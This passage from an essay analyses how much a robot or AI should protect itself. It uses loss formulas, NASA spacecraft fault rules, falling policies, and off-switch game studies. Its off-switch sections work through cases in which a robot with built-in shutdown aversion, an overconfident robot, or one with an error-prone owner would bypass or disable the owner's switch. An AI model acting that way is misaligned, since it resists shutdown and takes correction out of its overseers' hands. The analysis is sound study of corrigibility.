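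*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period and used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said there was no equivalent alternative. A post could count under two reasons. Service and attachment were often hard to separate, since 63% of the posts that mentioned personal support or a history of working together also mentioned trust or the relationship.

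The protests are evidence that these users were attached to a personality rather than to a particular object, as an admirer of Diana's dress is. Their conversations could run on any of OpenAI's servers, and they had no reason to care which one. They objected that GPT-5 was different from GPT-4o, and an identical copy of GPT-4o would have given them back nearly everything they had lost.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the literature on companion AI supports reading the protest as grief, and not as a rational assessment of lost capability. That reading is too simple for users who had built their work around the model. A newer model can be more capable and still work less well for someone who has spent a year learning to work with the old one.

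A further 29% of the posts in Wu's study that gave reasons concerned users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision. These objections are not really about losing property, a service or an attachment, since a user who objects that nobody asked her might have let GPT-4o go if OpenAI had given her the choice.

Both studies looked only at people who posted under a protest hashtag, and Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final withdrawal, it said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. This understates how many people wanted the model, because only paying customers could select it, but most users had evidently moved on. A minority still cared a great deal, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were revolting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. A machine that adds up everyone's preferences has to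 consider both how many people would miss it and how much.

### People who want machines broken

Some people would rather see a machine damaged. In 2015 vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot that had hitchhiked across several countries. Passers-by have kicked and tipped over delivery robots. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco set fire to an empty driverless Waymo car, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. Even in Riddoch and Cross's laboratory, seven people thought about how to do Pepper the most damage, one of them because the experimenter had called it shatterproof.

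Not everyone who wants a machine gone is acting out of spite. Wu quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning it did not reliably behave as it should, and hoped it would die soon. A resident who wants a delivery robot gone because it blocks the pavement would probably be just as happy if it moved out of the way.

A machine's property value and service value don't depend on public feeling, since a burned car costs its owner the same however the public feels about it. But public feeling can count against a machine as well as for it. The destruction of hitchBOT presumably pleased its attackers, but it upset many other people, who wrote about it as a murder. Whether a robot should give any weight to a vandal's pleasure is a separate moral question.

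### Bryson's case for machines that nobody needs to save

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, would rather people did not become attached to machines in this way. In "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), she argues that robots are tools people own, and that people are responsible for the goals they build into them. (She has since regretted the title because of the history it brings to mind. She meant that nobody should build a machine that could be wronged by being owned.) She worries that people will give robots time and care they could have given each other, and that makers will escape blame if the public holds a robot responsible for its own actions.

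In her view, designers can therefore help people by making robots that nobody feels obliged to save. They should make it obvious that a robot is a machine and back up whatever it has learned, so that its owner can leave it in a burning house without hesitation.

This would affect the three values differently. In the earlier puddle example, a breakdown cost the household $200 for a motor, $90 in lost help and $10 in hurt feelings. A backup would not reduce the cost of the motor, though cheaper standard parts might. If a spare robot with the old one's memory could arrive after one day instead of seven, the lost help would fall to about $13. The hurt feelings might disappear or stay at $10, depending on whether the family accepts the spare as the same robot. The total would fall from $300 to between $213 and $223, and a robot with derived self-protection should become correspondingly less cautious.

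Backups protect people against accidents but not against a company's decision to stop supporting a machine, because a stored copy is of no use to them if nobody will run it. Jibo's owners needed somebody to keep the servers running, and GPT-4o's users needed OpenAI to keep offering the model.

Designers may also find it difficult to prevent attachment. After two minutes with an industrial arm, Oberlender and Erel's students saw its shutdown as a death. The gentler shutdown was less upsetting, but students who saw it also rated the arm as more likeable and lifelike. Making a robot's shutdown less distressing may therefore also make people fonder of the robot.

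However, Bryson has a good point about the harm attachment can do. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) warns that it can make later safety updates politically or commercially difficult, and OpenAI did keep GPT-4o available for another six months after the first protests. Her advice suits a laundry robot, since the family loses little by not being fond of it, but it is harder to apply to a companion, because the bond is much of what the user wants. Some users credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, and a version designed to keep them at a distance might not have helped as much. Bryson could reply that such users are at the mercy of whichever company runs their companion, as happened with GPT-4o.

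Bryson and Russell agree that a machine should not value its own existence, but they differ over what to do about people who value it. Russell's machine takes people's existing attachments into account, while Bryson wants designers to prevent many of them from forming. If those designers succeeded, a machine built on Russell's principles would learn that its loss mattered less to people, and would do less to protect itself.

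## How much should the machine spend or risk to stay intact?

If people would lose 2,050 euros when a robot breaks, the robot has a reason to protect itself, but it shouldn't cause them 3,000 euros' worth of trouble to do so. How much trouble is worthwhile depends on how much people would lose, how likely the damage is, and how much a precaution would reduce that chance.

### From Alice and Bob to a robot

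*Human Compatible* contains no formula for a machine's self-protection, but one of its notes gives a formula for how much people care about each other. Alice's utility, a number that measures how well things are going by her own preferences, is

U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B

Here w_A is Alice's own well-being, w_B is Bob's, and C_AB measures how much she cares about him. If C_AB is 0.1, Alice would give up one unit of her own well-being to give Bob more than ten.

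Russell applies this formula only to people, so using it for a robot means adapting it. Let m stand for the robot's physical condition, and let each person's utility be their own well-being plus some concern for that condition:

U_1 = w_1 + C_1 m, U_2 = w_2 + C_2 m, and so on

A purely altruistic machine gives its own condition a weight of zero and adds up everyone's utilities. Each person counts once, because Russell provisionally suggests treating everyone equally. The robot's utility is therefore

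U_R = 0 × m + U_1 + U_2 + … = (w_1 + w_2 + …) + (C_1 + C_2 + …) m

The robot still has a reason to avoid damage, because m enters through other people's preferences. The C terms make up its attachment value. If a grandmother would pay 70 euros to save the robot from being wrecked, her grandson 30 and the neighbour nothing, its attachment value is 100 euros. Damage also lowers some of the w terms, because somebody has to pay for a new robot (its property value) or wait longer for dinner (its service value).

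For this to work, people have to care about the robot's condition, not its utility. Russell warns in his note of circularity if Alice cares about Bob's overall utility while Bob cares about hers. The problem is worse for a robot whose utility consists entirely of other people's. If a single owner gives the robot's utility weight C, then U_H = w_H + C U_R and U_R = U_H, so U_H = w_H / (1 − C). If C is 0.5, all utilities double and no decision changes. If C is 1, the equation generally has no solution, and if C is 1.5, the robot prefers the outcomes that are worse for its owner. Using m avoids the problem because a dent in the robot's leg doesn't depend on how well things are going for its owner.

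### The loss and the limit

Suppose an accident would destroy the robot. The loss to people, L, is

L = min(R + S, V) − K + A

- R is the cost of an equally good replacement.
- S is the value of the service people miss while they wait for it.
- V is the value of all the service the old robot would still have provided.
- K is the scrap value of the wreck.
- A is the attachment value.

The formula takes the smaller of R + S and V because the owner can either replace the robot or do without it, and she will choose whichever costs her less. Adding V to R + S would count the same loss twice.

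Suppose a delivery robot costs 2,000 euros to replace, its customers would miss 150 euros' worth of service in the meantime, and it would otherwise have done 5,000 euros' worth of work. Replacing it is cheaper than doing without, so the first term is 2,150 euros. Subtracting the 200 euros the wreck would fetch and adding the attachment value of 100 euros gives a loss of 2,050 euros.

A precaution that costs people c and lowers the chance of destruction from p₀ to p₁ is worthwhile if

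(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

If the robot can remove a 2% risk of destruction entirely, doing so is worth up to 41 euros. A detour that only lowers the risk from 2% to 0.5% is worth up to 30.75 euros. If the robot faces a 50% chance of destruction whatever it does, it has no reason to spend anything on trying to avoid it.

A warranty, like insurance, only moves a loss to somebody else. Suppose the maker replaces the robot free of charge and the wreck is worth nothing. The owner's side loses only the 150 euros of service and the 100 euros of attachment, so avoiding the 2% risk is worth 5 euros to them. But if building the new robot costs the maker 1,200 euros, people stand to lose 1,450 euros in total, and the robot should spend up to 29 euros to avoid the risk. The 5-euro limit is right only if the replacement costs nobody anything, perhaps because the maker has surplus robots it can't sell. Similarly,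 if much of the price of an ordinary replacement is profit, that part should be subtracted from the loss, since the maker gains it.

Adding up euros also treats a euro as equally important to everyone. This matters when one person bears the cost of protecting another person's robot, because losing 40 euros in wages to a delay may hurt a cleaner more than losing 41 euros hurts a hotel chain.

The most important downsides of protecting the machine are risks to people. Suppose the detour goes through a crowded corridor, where the robot might knock somebody over, and people value avoiding a serious injury at 1,000,000 euros. The detour saves them 41 euros on average, so it isn't worth taking if it adds an injury risk of more than about 4 in 100,000.

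By the same sum, a robot facing certain destruction could impose an injury risk of up to about 2 in 1,000 on bystanders to save itself. Many people would object to bearing that risk for somebody else's delivery robot, even if the company that owned it paid them afterwards. The robot has to count this objection as a preference too, which lowers the limit. An engineer might prefer to set a fixed limit on the risk to bystanders instead of trusting the robot to get the sum right.

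### Backups and cheap replacements

A backup mainly reduces S. Suppose 100 of the 150 euros of missed service comes from the weeks a new robot would need to learn which doorbells work and which gates stick. If the new robot can load the old one's memory, the loss falls from 2,050 to 1,950 euros.

A backup saves less as it gets older, so it may be worth making a fresh one before a dangerous trip. If the backup costs one euro in time and electricity and would save 100 euros of relearning, the robot should make it before any trip with more than a 1% chance of destruction. For a program with no body, a backup can prevent almost all of the loss, because starting another copy may cost only a few cents. Fisher writes that a fully capable AI should recognise that losing one AI does not mean losing them all.

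A cheap replacement limits the combined loss of property value and service value. If an equally good robot costs 100 euros and people would miss 10 euros' worth of service before it arrived, the combined loss is at most 110 euros, even if the old robot would have done 5,000 euros' worth of work. This assumes that the owner can get the replacement. A family that cannot afford one loses the old robot's remaining service instead.

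Attachment value has no such cap. If a grandmother would pay 3,000 euros to keep this particular robot, and the wreck is worth nothing, the loss is 3,110 euros. Avoiding a 2% risk of that loss is then worth 62.20 euros, one and a half times the figure for the delivery robot, even though her robot costs a twentieth as much to replace. A backup lowers this figure only if she would accept the copy as the same robot.

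### Age, scarcity and a life at stake

Age reduces V. Suppose the delivery robot has 300 euros' worth of work left in it, after which the company will sell it for 200 euros in scrap. The company would not spend 2,000 euros to replace so little work, so it would do without. V includes the later sale, because an intact robot would also have brought in that money. V is therefore 500 euros, the loss is 500 − 200 + 100 = 400 euros, and the limit for a 2% risk is 8 euros. Leaving out the later sale would understate the loss, and for a robot on its last day of work it could make a crash appear to earn the company 200 euros.

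Scarcity raises the limit. If the maker has closed and no other robot can do the job, the owner cannot choose R + S and loses V. In the original example, the loss rises to 4,900 euros and the limit to 98 euros.

When somebody's life depends on the robot, losing it can cost far more, but the robot may still have to take more risks. Suppose it is carrying a defibrillator to a man whose heart has stopped, and its arrival would raise his chance of survival by ten percentage points. If people value saving his life at 5,000,000 euros, losing the robot on the way costs them an extra 500,000 euros, so avoiding a 2% risk of losing it is worth about 10,000 euros. But if a one-minute detour would lower his chance of survival by one percentage point, the detour costs 50,000 euros, and the robot should take the dangerous route. On the way back, its limit is 41 euros again and a minute's delay costs almost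 nothing, so it should take the detour.

The robot will often be unsure how much its owner would lose. If it cannot ask her, it should use the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she would lose 250 euros, and a 10% chance that she would lose 20,050 because the robot holds the only recordings of her late husband. The average is 2,230 euros, so avoiding a 2% risk is worth 44.60 euros, compared with only 5 if the robot used the most likely loss.

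Asking her or copying the recordings would be better still. If the errand can wait, the robot also has a reason to stay out of danger until she answers, because its destruction can't be undone.

### How NASA decides what a spacecraft may risk

Spacecraft are a useful test of the formula because they are expensive, hard to repair, and often too far away for anyone to help in time. Engineers' decisions about them show whether people want a machine to protect itself more or less when its value or the sacrifice needed to protect it changes. The engineers judge people's losses beforehand and load the resulting rules, so spacecraft do not test whether a machine can work out those losses for itself.

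NASA (2024) sorts its robotic missions into four classes, from A (least risk tolerated) to D (most). Class A is normally for missions with very high priority and very high complexity. A presentation from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center also lists cost, lifetime and limited opportunities to fly among the attributes that determine a mission's class. According to SpaceNews, Class D science missions cost at most $150 million before launch, and NASA could fly them again if needed. The James Webb Space Telescope and the Mars 2020 rover are in Class A and have no chance of a second flight. In the formula, the loss is roughly R + S for a Class D mission and V for the telescope.

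The Goddard presentation also describes a "Do No Harm" category of instruments below Class D. These instruments have no required lifetime, and NASA does not declare a mishap if one fails to work. They only have to avoid harming the space station or spacecraft that carries them.

Some of NASA's rules apply equally to every class of mission. A cheap Class D mission must meet the same requirements on orbital debris, nuclear safety and the contamination of other worlds as an expensive one, and the classes do not apply to vehicles that carry people. NASA lets managers trade a robotic spacecraft's own safety against money and science, but gives them much less freedom to trade away the safety of anything else. This resembles the firm ceiling on injury risk more than a single calculation in which a large enough benefit can justify any risk.

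### Safe mode, and when to do without it

A spacecraft that detects something wrong usually stops work and waits for help. JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025) describes this "safe mode" as a precaution in which the craft suspends nonessential functions and focuses on tasks such as communication and power management. Juno, which orbits Jupiter, entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025, about an hour before its closest approach to the planet and again 45 minutes after it. Early signs pointed to Jupiter's intense radiation belts as the cause. The spacecraft rebooted its computer, turned its antenna towards Earth and switched off its science instruments for the rest of the flyby.

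Scientists lost observations, but this was Juno's 71st close approach, and the next was due on 7 May. Missing one flyby is much less serious than losing the spacecraft, so even a small reduction in the chance of losing Juno could justify it.

New Horizons had only one chance to see Pluto up close, on 14 July 2015. *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*, by Rogers and Flanigan, describes how engineers changed the spacecraft's response to faults for that flyby. During the cruise, a serious fault would make it suspend its commands and point towards Earth or the Sun to wait for instructions. For nine days, starting a week before closest approach, the engineers put it into an "Encounter State", in which its fault protection would keep the commands running and preserve as many observations as it could.

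An accident shortly before the flyby showed how the ordinary rule worked. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports from a NASA briefing that the main computer overloaded on 4 July while compressing data and storing the flyby commands at the same time. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer and went into safe mode. NASA found no fault in the hardware or software and traced the problem to a timing flaw in the commands.

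The team lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from that day until the end of the close approach. Alan Stern, who led the science team, chose to give up some of them so that everyone could concentrate on preparing for the flyby. None of the 30 was necessary for the mission's main goals.

A four-day wait would have been disastrous ten days later, during the closest approach. Engineers could not have stepped in, because a signal from the spacecraft took about four and a half hours to reach Earth. In encounter mode, the computer would have restarted and rejoined its schedule within about seven minutes. The team had planned every top-priority observation at least twice, far enough apart that one restart could not ruin both attempts.

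The survival of New Horizons had probably never mattered more than it did near Pluto, though the engineers may seem to have cared less about it there. According to Lakdawalla's notes, 99% of the data would still be on board at the end of the nine days. Rogers and Flanigan write that sending it all home would take more than a year. If the spacecraft had broken down in that time, scientists would have lost whatever it had not yet sent.

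It made sense to keep going because stopping would now sacrifice much more of the mission's value. Suppose, using invented figures, that scientists valued the flyby at 100 points and everything afterwards at 20, so that losing the spacecraft before the flyby would lose all 120. If a few days in safe mode during the cruise would lose one point, they were worthwhile whenever they lowered the chance of losing the spacecraft by more than 0.83 percentage points. If the same few days near Pluto would lose 90 points, they had to lower that chance by more than 75 percentage points. The robot with the defibrillator should take the dangerous route for the same reason.

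The engineers still planned for some protection. If they had found dangerous debris near Pluto, they could have sent New Horizons along a different path, with its large dish antenna facing forwards as a shield. That would have limited the observations around closest approach but left the rest of the nine-day plan unchanged. They were prepared to give up some of the best science if the danger turned out to be serious enough.

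After the Pluto flyby, the ordinary rule applied again. NASA's *New Horizons Exits Brief Safe Mode, Recovery Operations Continue* reports that an error in loading commands put the spacecraft, then on its way to its next target, into safe mode for just over a day. It had nothing urgent to observe, so waiting did little harm.

### An old rover and a deliberate crash

In 2007 NASA sent the Mars rover Opportunity into Victoria Crater, though nobody was sure it could climb out again. NASA hoped the rocks exposed inside would hold a record of the planet's ancient environment. According to JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Ready for Descent Into Crater*, Stern, then in charge of NASA's science missions, called the descent "a calculated risk worth taking", particularly because the mission had far exceeded its original goals. The rover had already lasted more than twelve times its intended 90 days.

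V depends only on what a machine can still do, so past success alone is not a reason to risk it. A rover that has exceeded its goals may still have its best work ahead of it. But Opportunity's age suggested it had little time left, and CBS News reported that the team wanted to send it into the crater while it still seemed healthy, before worn-out parts could trap it there. Waiting would have made the descent more dangerous, and the crater would have been just as interesting. The rover climbed out in 2008 and kept working until 2018, so anyone who expected it to break down soon had put V much too low. A machine that estimates its own remaining life could make the same mistake and take risks too freely.

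NASA deliberately destroyed the Cassini spacecraft, which had orbited Saturn since 2004. Cassini was running out of the fuel it needed to change course, and once that was gone, NASA could not have kept it from someday hitting Enceladus or Titan. Both moons may have conditions suitable for life or its early chemistry, and NASA's *Grand Finale Overview* explains that a crash could have contaminated them and spoiled later studies.

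According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Scientists Engineered Cassini's Final Demise*, the team ruled out crashing Cassini into Saturn's rings because it could not show that the debris would miss the moons. It also rejected a permanent orbit because Titan's gravity might eventually have thrown the spacecraft into a moon.

People therefore risked losing more than they could gain by keeping Cassini intact, so V in the formula had become negative. NASA called the end of a mission "always sad", so Cassini still had some attachment value, but not enough to outweigh the danger to the moons.

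Cassini's approaching end also made other risks acceptable. From April 2017 the spacecraft made 22 passes through the gap between Saturn and its rings, where no spacecraft had been before. NASA had considered these dives too risky earlier in the mission, when an accident would have meant losing years of observations. When Cassini entered Saturn's atmosphere on 15 September, nothing could have saved it, and it fired its thrusters only to keep its antenna pointed at Earth and send back data for as long as it could.

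Fisher suggests that an AI that knows it will end someday might aim for "self-preservation until the optimal time". That describes Cassini well, as long as people's preferences determine the optimal time.

### Robots that learn how to fall

A humanoid robot that loses its balance has less than a second to protect itself, so its engineers have to decide in advance which damage matters most. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people sometimes sacrifice an arm or a leg to save their head, and that their bodies heal. A commercial robot with a broken wrist has to stop work and wait for a repair that costs money. In terms of the formula, people may miss as much service while a wrist is repaired as while a head is repaired, even if the wrist costs much less.

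Penalising damage worked better than rewarding a protective movement when Shi and colleagues trained a simulated robot, by trial and error, to fall safely. They first rewarded the robot for bracing with its arms, and it rammed them straight into the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. In a later attempt, with penalties for impacts and overloaded joints, it learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spread the force of the fall.

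*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on differences between parts. Its impact penalty gives a weight of 1,000 to the head and hands, 1 to the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 to the torso, thighs and elbows. The paper bases these weights on replacement cost and on how much the robot needs each part, which correspond to property value and service value. A head is unlikely to cost a thousand times as much as a shin, so the weights are closer to a ranking of the parts than a measure of their relative prices.

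The protective movements begin only when a small program detects a fall that the robot can no longer prevent. In simulation, they reduced the peak force of impact by 68.3% and the peak twisting force on the joints by 78.4%. The share of falls that hit a protected part dropped from 99% to 0.7%.

These figures compare the trained robot with one that keeps trying to walk as it falls. Letting the joints go slack works better than trying to walk, and the trained fall reduced the peak impact by about 59% compared with slack joints. On a real Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, Meng and colleagues found that the total push from the ground over a tenth of a second was 22.1% lower than with slack joints. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it would not yet help a robot at the top of a staircase.

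Neither system has to decide whether avoiding a fall is worth giving up a task. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that makes this choice during a flip. Fifty times a second, the robot estimates whether it can finish safely. If not, it abandons the flip and tries to land on its feet, and if that also looks hopeless, it falls in a way that protects its head and hands. In simulation with random disturbances, a G1 robot without this system completed 62.1% of its front flips and hit its head in 27.7% of attempts. With the system, it completed 59.6% and hit its head in 1.6%.

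In 1,000 attempts, the system thus prevents 261 blows to the head, but the robot completes 25 fewer flips. Most owners would accept that. It is harder to decide how cautious the robot should be. Ju and colleagues also tested a setting at which it gives up less readily. At that setting, it completed about 62% of its flips, as many as with no protection, and hit its head in 4.6% of attempts.

Moving from that setting to the more cautious one prevents another 30 blows to the head per 1,000 attempts, but again results in 25 fewer completed flips. Counting only damage to the head, the extra caution is worthwhile if avoiding a blow is worth more to the owner than about five-sixths of a completed flip. That is almost certainly true in a laboratory, where the team can try again, but it might not be true for a film crew with time for only one take.

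Ju and colleagues chose the more cautious setting by limiting how often the robot would interrupt a flip that was going well. They did not consider what a flip or a new head was worth to anyone. A robot with derived self-protection would have to adjust the setting to its owner's losses, much as the New Horizons team changed the fault rules for Pluto. On a real humanoid, the LimX Oli, the manoeuvre the system selected achieved its aim in 15 of 18 trials. This suggests the choice can work outside simulation, though 18 trials are too few to say how reliably.

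None of these training methods penalizes the robot for hitting a person, although full-scale humanoids weigh 30 to 80 kilograms, according to Meng and colleagues. Suppose a protective fall prevents 1,500 euros of damage on average but swings an arm out further than an ordinary fall would. At 1,000,000 euros per serious injury, people would be better off with the ordinary fall if the wider swing raised the chance of such an injury by more than 1.5 in 1,000.

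## Does it give way when its owner wants it switched off or destroyed?

A delivery robot's owner may reach for the off switch when the robot has calculated that it should finish its round. If the robot's only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, the owner's decision should normally outweigh the robot's estimate, because she knows what she wants and the robot can only infer it. Russell helped formalize this reasoning as a small mathematical game.

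### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with an off switch that its owner can press and the robot can disable. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much its owner would gain or lose by it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

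In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the eighth chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines that Robbie is Harriet's personal assistant and has found her an expensive hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is worth 10 on average. Not booking is worth 0. If those were his only choices, Robbie should book, even though there is a 40% chance that Harriet will be unhappy.

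If Robbie waits, Harriet will stop him in the 40% of cases where the booking is bad, for a value of 0. In the other 60% she will let him go ahead, and the booking will be worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. That is 0.4 × 20 = 8 more than booking at once, because Harriet stops the bad bookings, which would lose her 20 on average.

Asking a person first can also keep a robot from giving up on a plan too early. If the range were −60 to +40, the average would be −10, and Robbie would drop the plan if he decided alone. Asking Harriet would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so he should still propose it.

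Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If U is the value of the action to the owner, waiting beats the robot's best choice on its own by

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

The first term is the benefit people would miss if the robot switched itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. In the hotel example they are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8, the smaller of the two. Neither term can be negative, so a robot whose owner always decides correctly never loses by waiting. It gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good.

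The proof works because the owner has a reason for pressing the switch. Suppose a faulty circuit would cut Robbie's power half the time, regardless of whether the hotel was good or bad. Leaving the circuit alone would be worth only 5, so he should get it fixed before booking. A robot can therefore protect itself from power cuts and still leave its owner's switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same distinction between an owner and a bolt of lightning.

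In the game, acting without asking amounts to disabling the switch, since both bypass the owner. But a real robot could start work without asking and still stop when told. The difference matters when asking is a nuisance. Russell points out that Robbie should bother Harriet less if her time is valuable, and in the hotel example he should ask only if the interruption lowers her payoff by less than 8. If it lowers her payoff by more, he should book without asking, but he has no reason to stop her from cancelling.

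### Adding self-protection

In Russell's example, neither Robbie nor Harriet loses anything when Robbie is switched off. Suppose instead that Harriet can stop the booking only by shutting him down in a way that damages him. Russell does not work out this case, but it is easy to do with his figures. Let s be the weight of the damage, in the same units as the value of the hotel.

If an engineer has built in an aversion to being off, and Harriet ignores it, she will still switch Robbie off in 40% of cases. In his calculation, waiting is now worth

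18 − 0.4s

Booking at once is still worth 10. When s exceeds 20, Robbie books without asking, and Harriet gets 10 on average instead of 18. This protects Robbie from damage that would not have made her any worse off.

Now suppose that s is Harriet's own loss, such as a repair bill. She will put up with a slightly bad hotel to avoid it, and will switch Robbie off only if the booking would cost her more than s. For s up to 40, waiting is worth

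18 − 0.4s + s²/200

The last term is what she saves by letting the mildly bad bookings through.

| Weight of the damage (s) | Waiting, if s is built in | Waiting, if s is Harriet's loss | Booking at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 10 | 14 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 6 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

When the loss is Harriet's own, waiting is never worse than booking at once. If s is above 40, she would never switch Robbie off over a hotel, so asking her makes no difference. Derived self-protection can therefore be strong without giving the robot a reason to disable the switch, because Harriet considers the damage when she decides.

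A smaller built-in bonus is enough to cause trouble in a robot that people value. Suppose Harriet would lose s by damaging Robbie, and the engineer adds a bonus of b on top. Robbie will bypass her once b exceeds (40 − s)/2, which is 20 if she would lose nothing and 5 if she would lose 30. The more she would lose by damaging him, the less she gains on balance by switching him off, so a smaller bonus can outweigh that gain.

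The loss may also fall on someone whose interests Harriet ignores, such as a neighbour who relies on the robot. The formula is then 18 − 0.4s again, although the loss is real.

### Owners who make mistakes

These sums assume that Harriet always makes the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the counterexample of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler isn't competent to correct it.

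Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, find that whether a robot should wait depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good for the owner, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and how often she decides correctly in each case. In the hotel example, suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability q, whatever the hotel is like. The good bookings are worth 18(1 − q) and the bad ones she lets through lose 8q, so waiting is worth 18 − 26q. Once q passes about 31%, waiting is worth less than 10, so Robbie should book without asking.

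An owner who is too quick to switch the robot off can give it a reason to bypass her. If she instead approved every booking, asking her would be worth 10, the same as not asking, so the robot would gain nothing by bypassing her.

Harriet may also misjudge what the robot is worth to her. Suppose damaging Robbie would be a loss of 30 to her, but she believes it would be no loss at all. She switches him off in 40% of cases, and waiting is worth 18 − 0.4 × 30 = 6, the same as if an engineer had built in an aversion of 30. So even a robot whose self-protection is entirely derived can have a reason to get around the switch, if it estimates her loss more accurately than she does. Waiting would be as good as booking at once only if she put the loss at 20 or more.

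It would be much better for the robot to tell Harriet that the shutdown will erase ten years of family photographs. She could then weigh that loss herself, and waiting would be worth 10.5. Telling her takes a few seconds and leaves the decision with her. It would also protect her if the robot had overestimated its own value, a mistake it would never discover if it disabled its switch.

### A robot that is too sure

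If the robot is already confident, a much smaller chance of error is enough to make it act without waiting for Harriet. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, changes the range of values for the hotel to between −10 and +90. Booking at once is then worth 40, and waiting for Harriet's answer is worth 40.5. If her answer has a probability ε of misleading the robot, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, compared with 31% in Russell's example.

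Harriet's answer can mislead the robot because it mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Neth concedes that a robot with reasonable beliefs may then be right not to defer. Making the robot uncertain about human preferences was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. But if the robot's starting beliefs determine whether it defers, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which Neth presumes is just as hard.

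The 1.2% figure holds only if mistakes are equally likely at high and low stakes. Suppose Harriet tosses a coin whenever the booking is worth between -5 and 5 to her, and otherwise answers correctly. She is wrong 5% of the time, but waiting is still worth 40.375, so Robbie should ask. Mistakes confined to low-stakes cases therefore do little to weaken the result. A bad telephone line is more of a problem, because it can garble an important answer as easily as a trivial one.

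Neth also questions whether a robot will always want more information. The off-switch result resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker expect to do worse. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. An engineer might prefer a robot that pays special attention to the worst case, but such a robot can have reason to avoid evidence because the evidence might mislead it. No real computer can be certain of updating perfectly, partly because the exact calculation is intractable in general.

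A robot that welcomes information from its owner may still disobey her when she wants to switch it off. If Harriet's answer has a 2% chance of being misleading, Robbie loses nothing by listening to it, as long as he can book the hotel anyway. Deferring to her means doing what she decides, which is worth slightly less than 40.

Neth shows that a robot is not guaranteed to let itself be switched off, but this does not show that robots will often resist. He replies that misleading signals are common, and that a single failure could be irreversible. Russell thinks the basic connection between uncertainty and deference will hold despite such complications. The calculations support him when the robot is unsure and its owner is fairly reliable, but they do not show that the robot will always stop.

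In the same chapter, Russell explains that Robbie becomes less uncertain about Harriet's preferences as he learns more about her. If his starting beliefs gave some probability to her true preferences, he will eventually become certain of them, and she will never need to switch him off. But he may become certain of something false if his starting beliefs ruled out the truth. For instance, a car whose designers never allowed for an owner who wants it wrecked could treat every order to crash as a mistake, even at a crash-test centre.

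Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that deferring to an owner who sometimes errs is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty. They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 unreliable choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases, and how precisely they tracked it made little difference. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that engineers should not rely on models, such as standard neural networks, that produce an estimate without measuring its uncertainty.

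Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is more willing to wait but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. A robot that has no idea what its owner wants can't tell which plan to propose.

### What the robot knows and its owner doesn't

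A perfectly rational owner may still lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, illustrates this with an AI assistant that helps a woman delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained for the job is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

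On version 1.0, running the old code is worth 3 and running the new code is worth −5, because the new code crashes the computer. On version 2.0, the old code fails harmlessly, which is worth −1, and the new code is worth 5. If the assistant always waits, the woman has to decide without knowing which code it has. She does best by stopping it on version 1.0, where running the code would be worth −1 on average, and letting it continue on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The expected value of this policy is 1.

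She and the assistant do better if it runs old code at once and waits for her decision only when it has new code. Running the old code is worth 1 on average. With new code, she stops the assistant on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, for an average value of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, so always deferring is not the best policy, even though the two share the same goal and neither makes a mistake.

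If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision in all four cases, for a value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. But in some games, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication means that the AI defers less often under the best policy.

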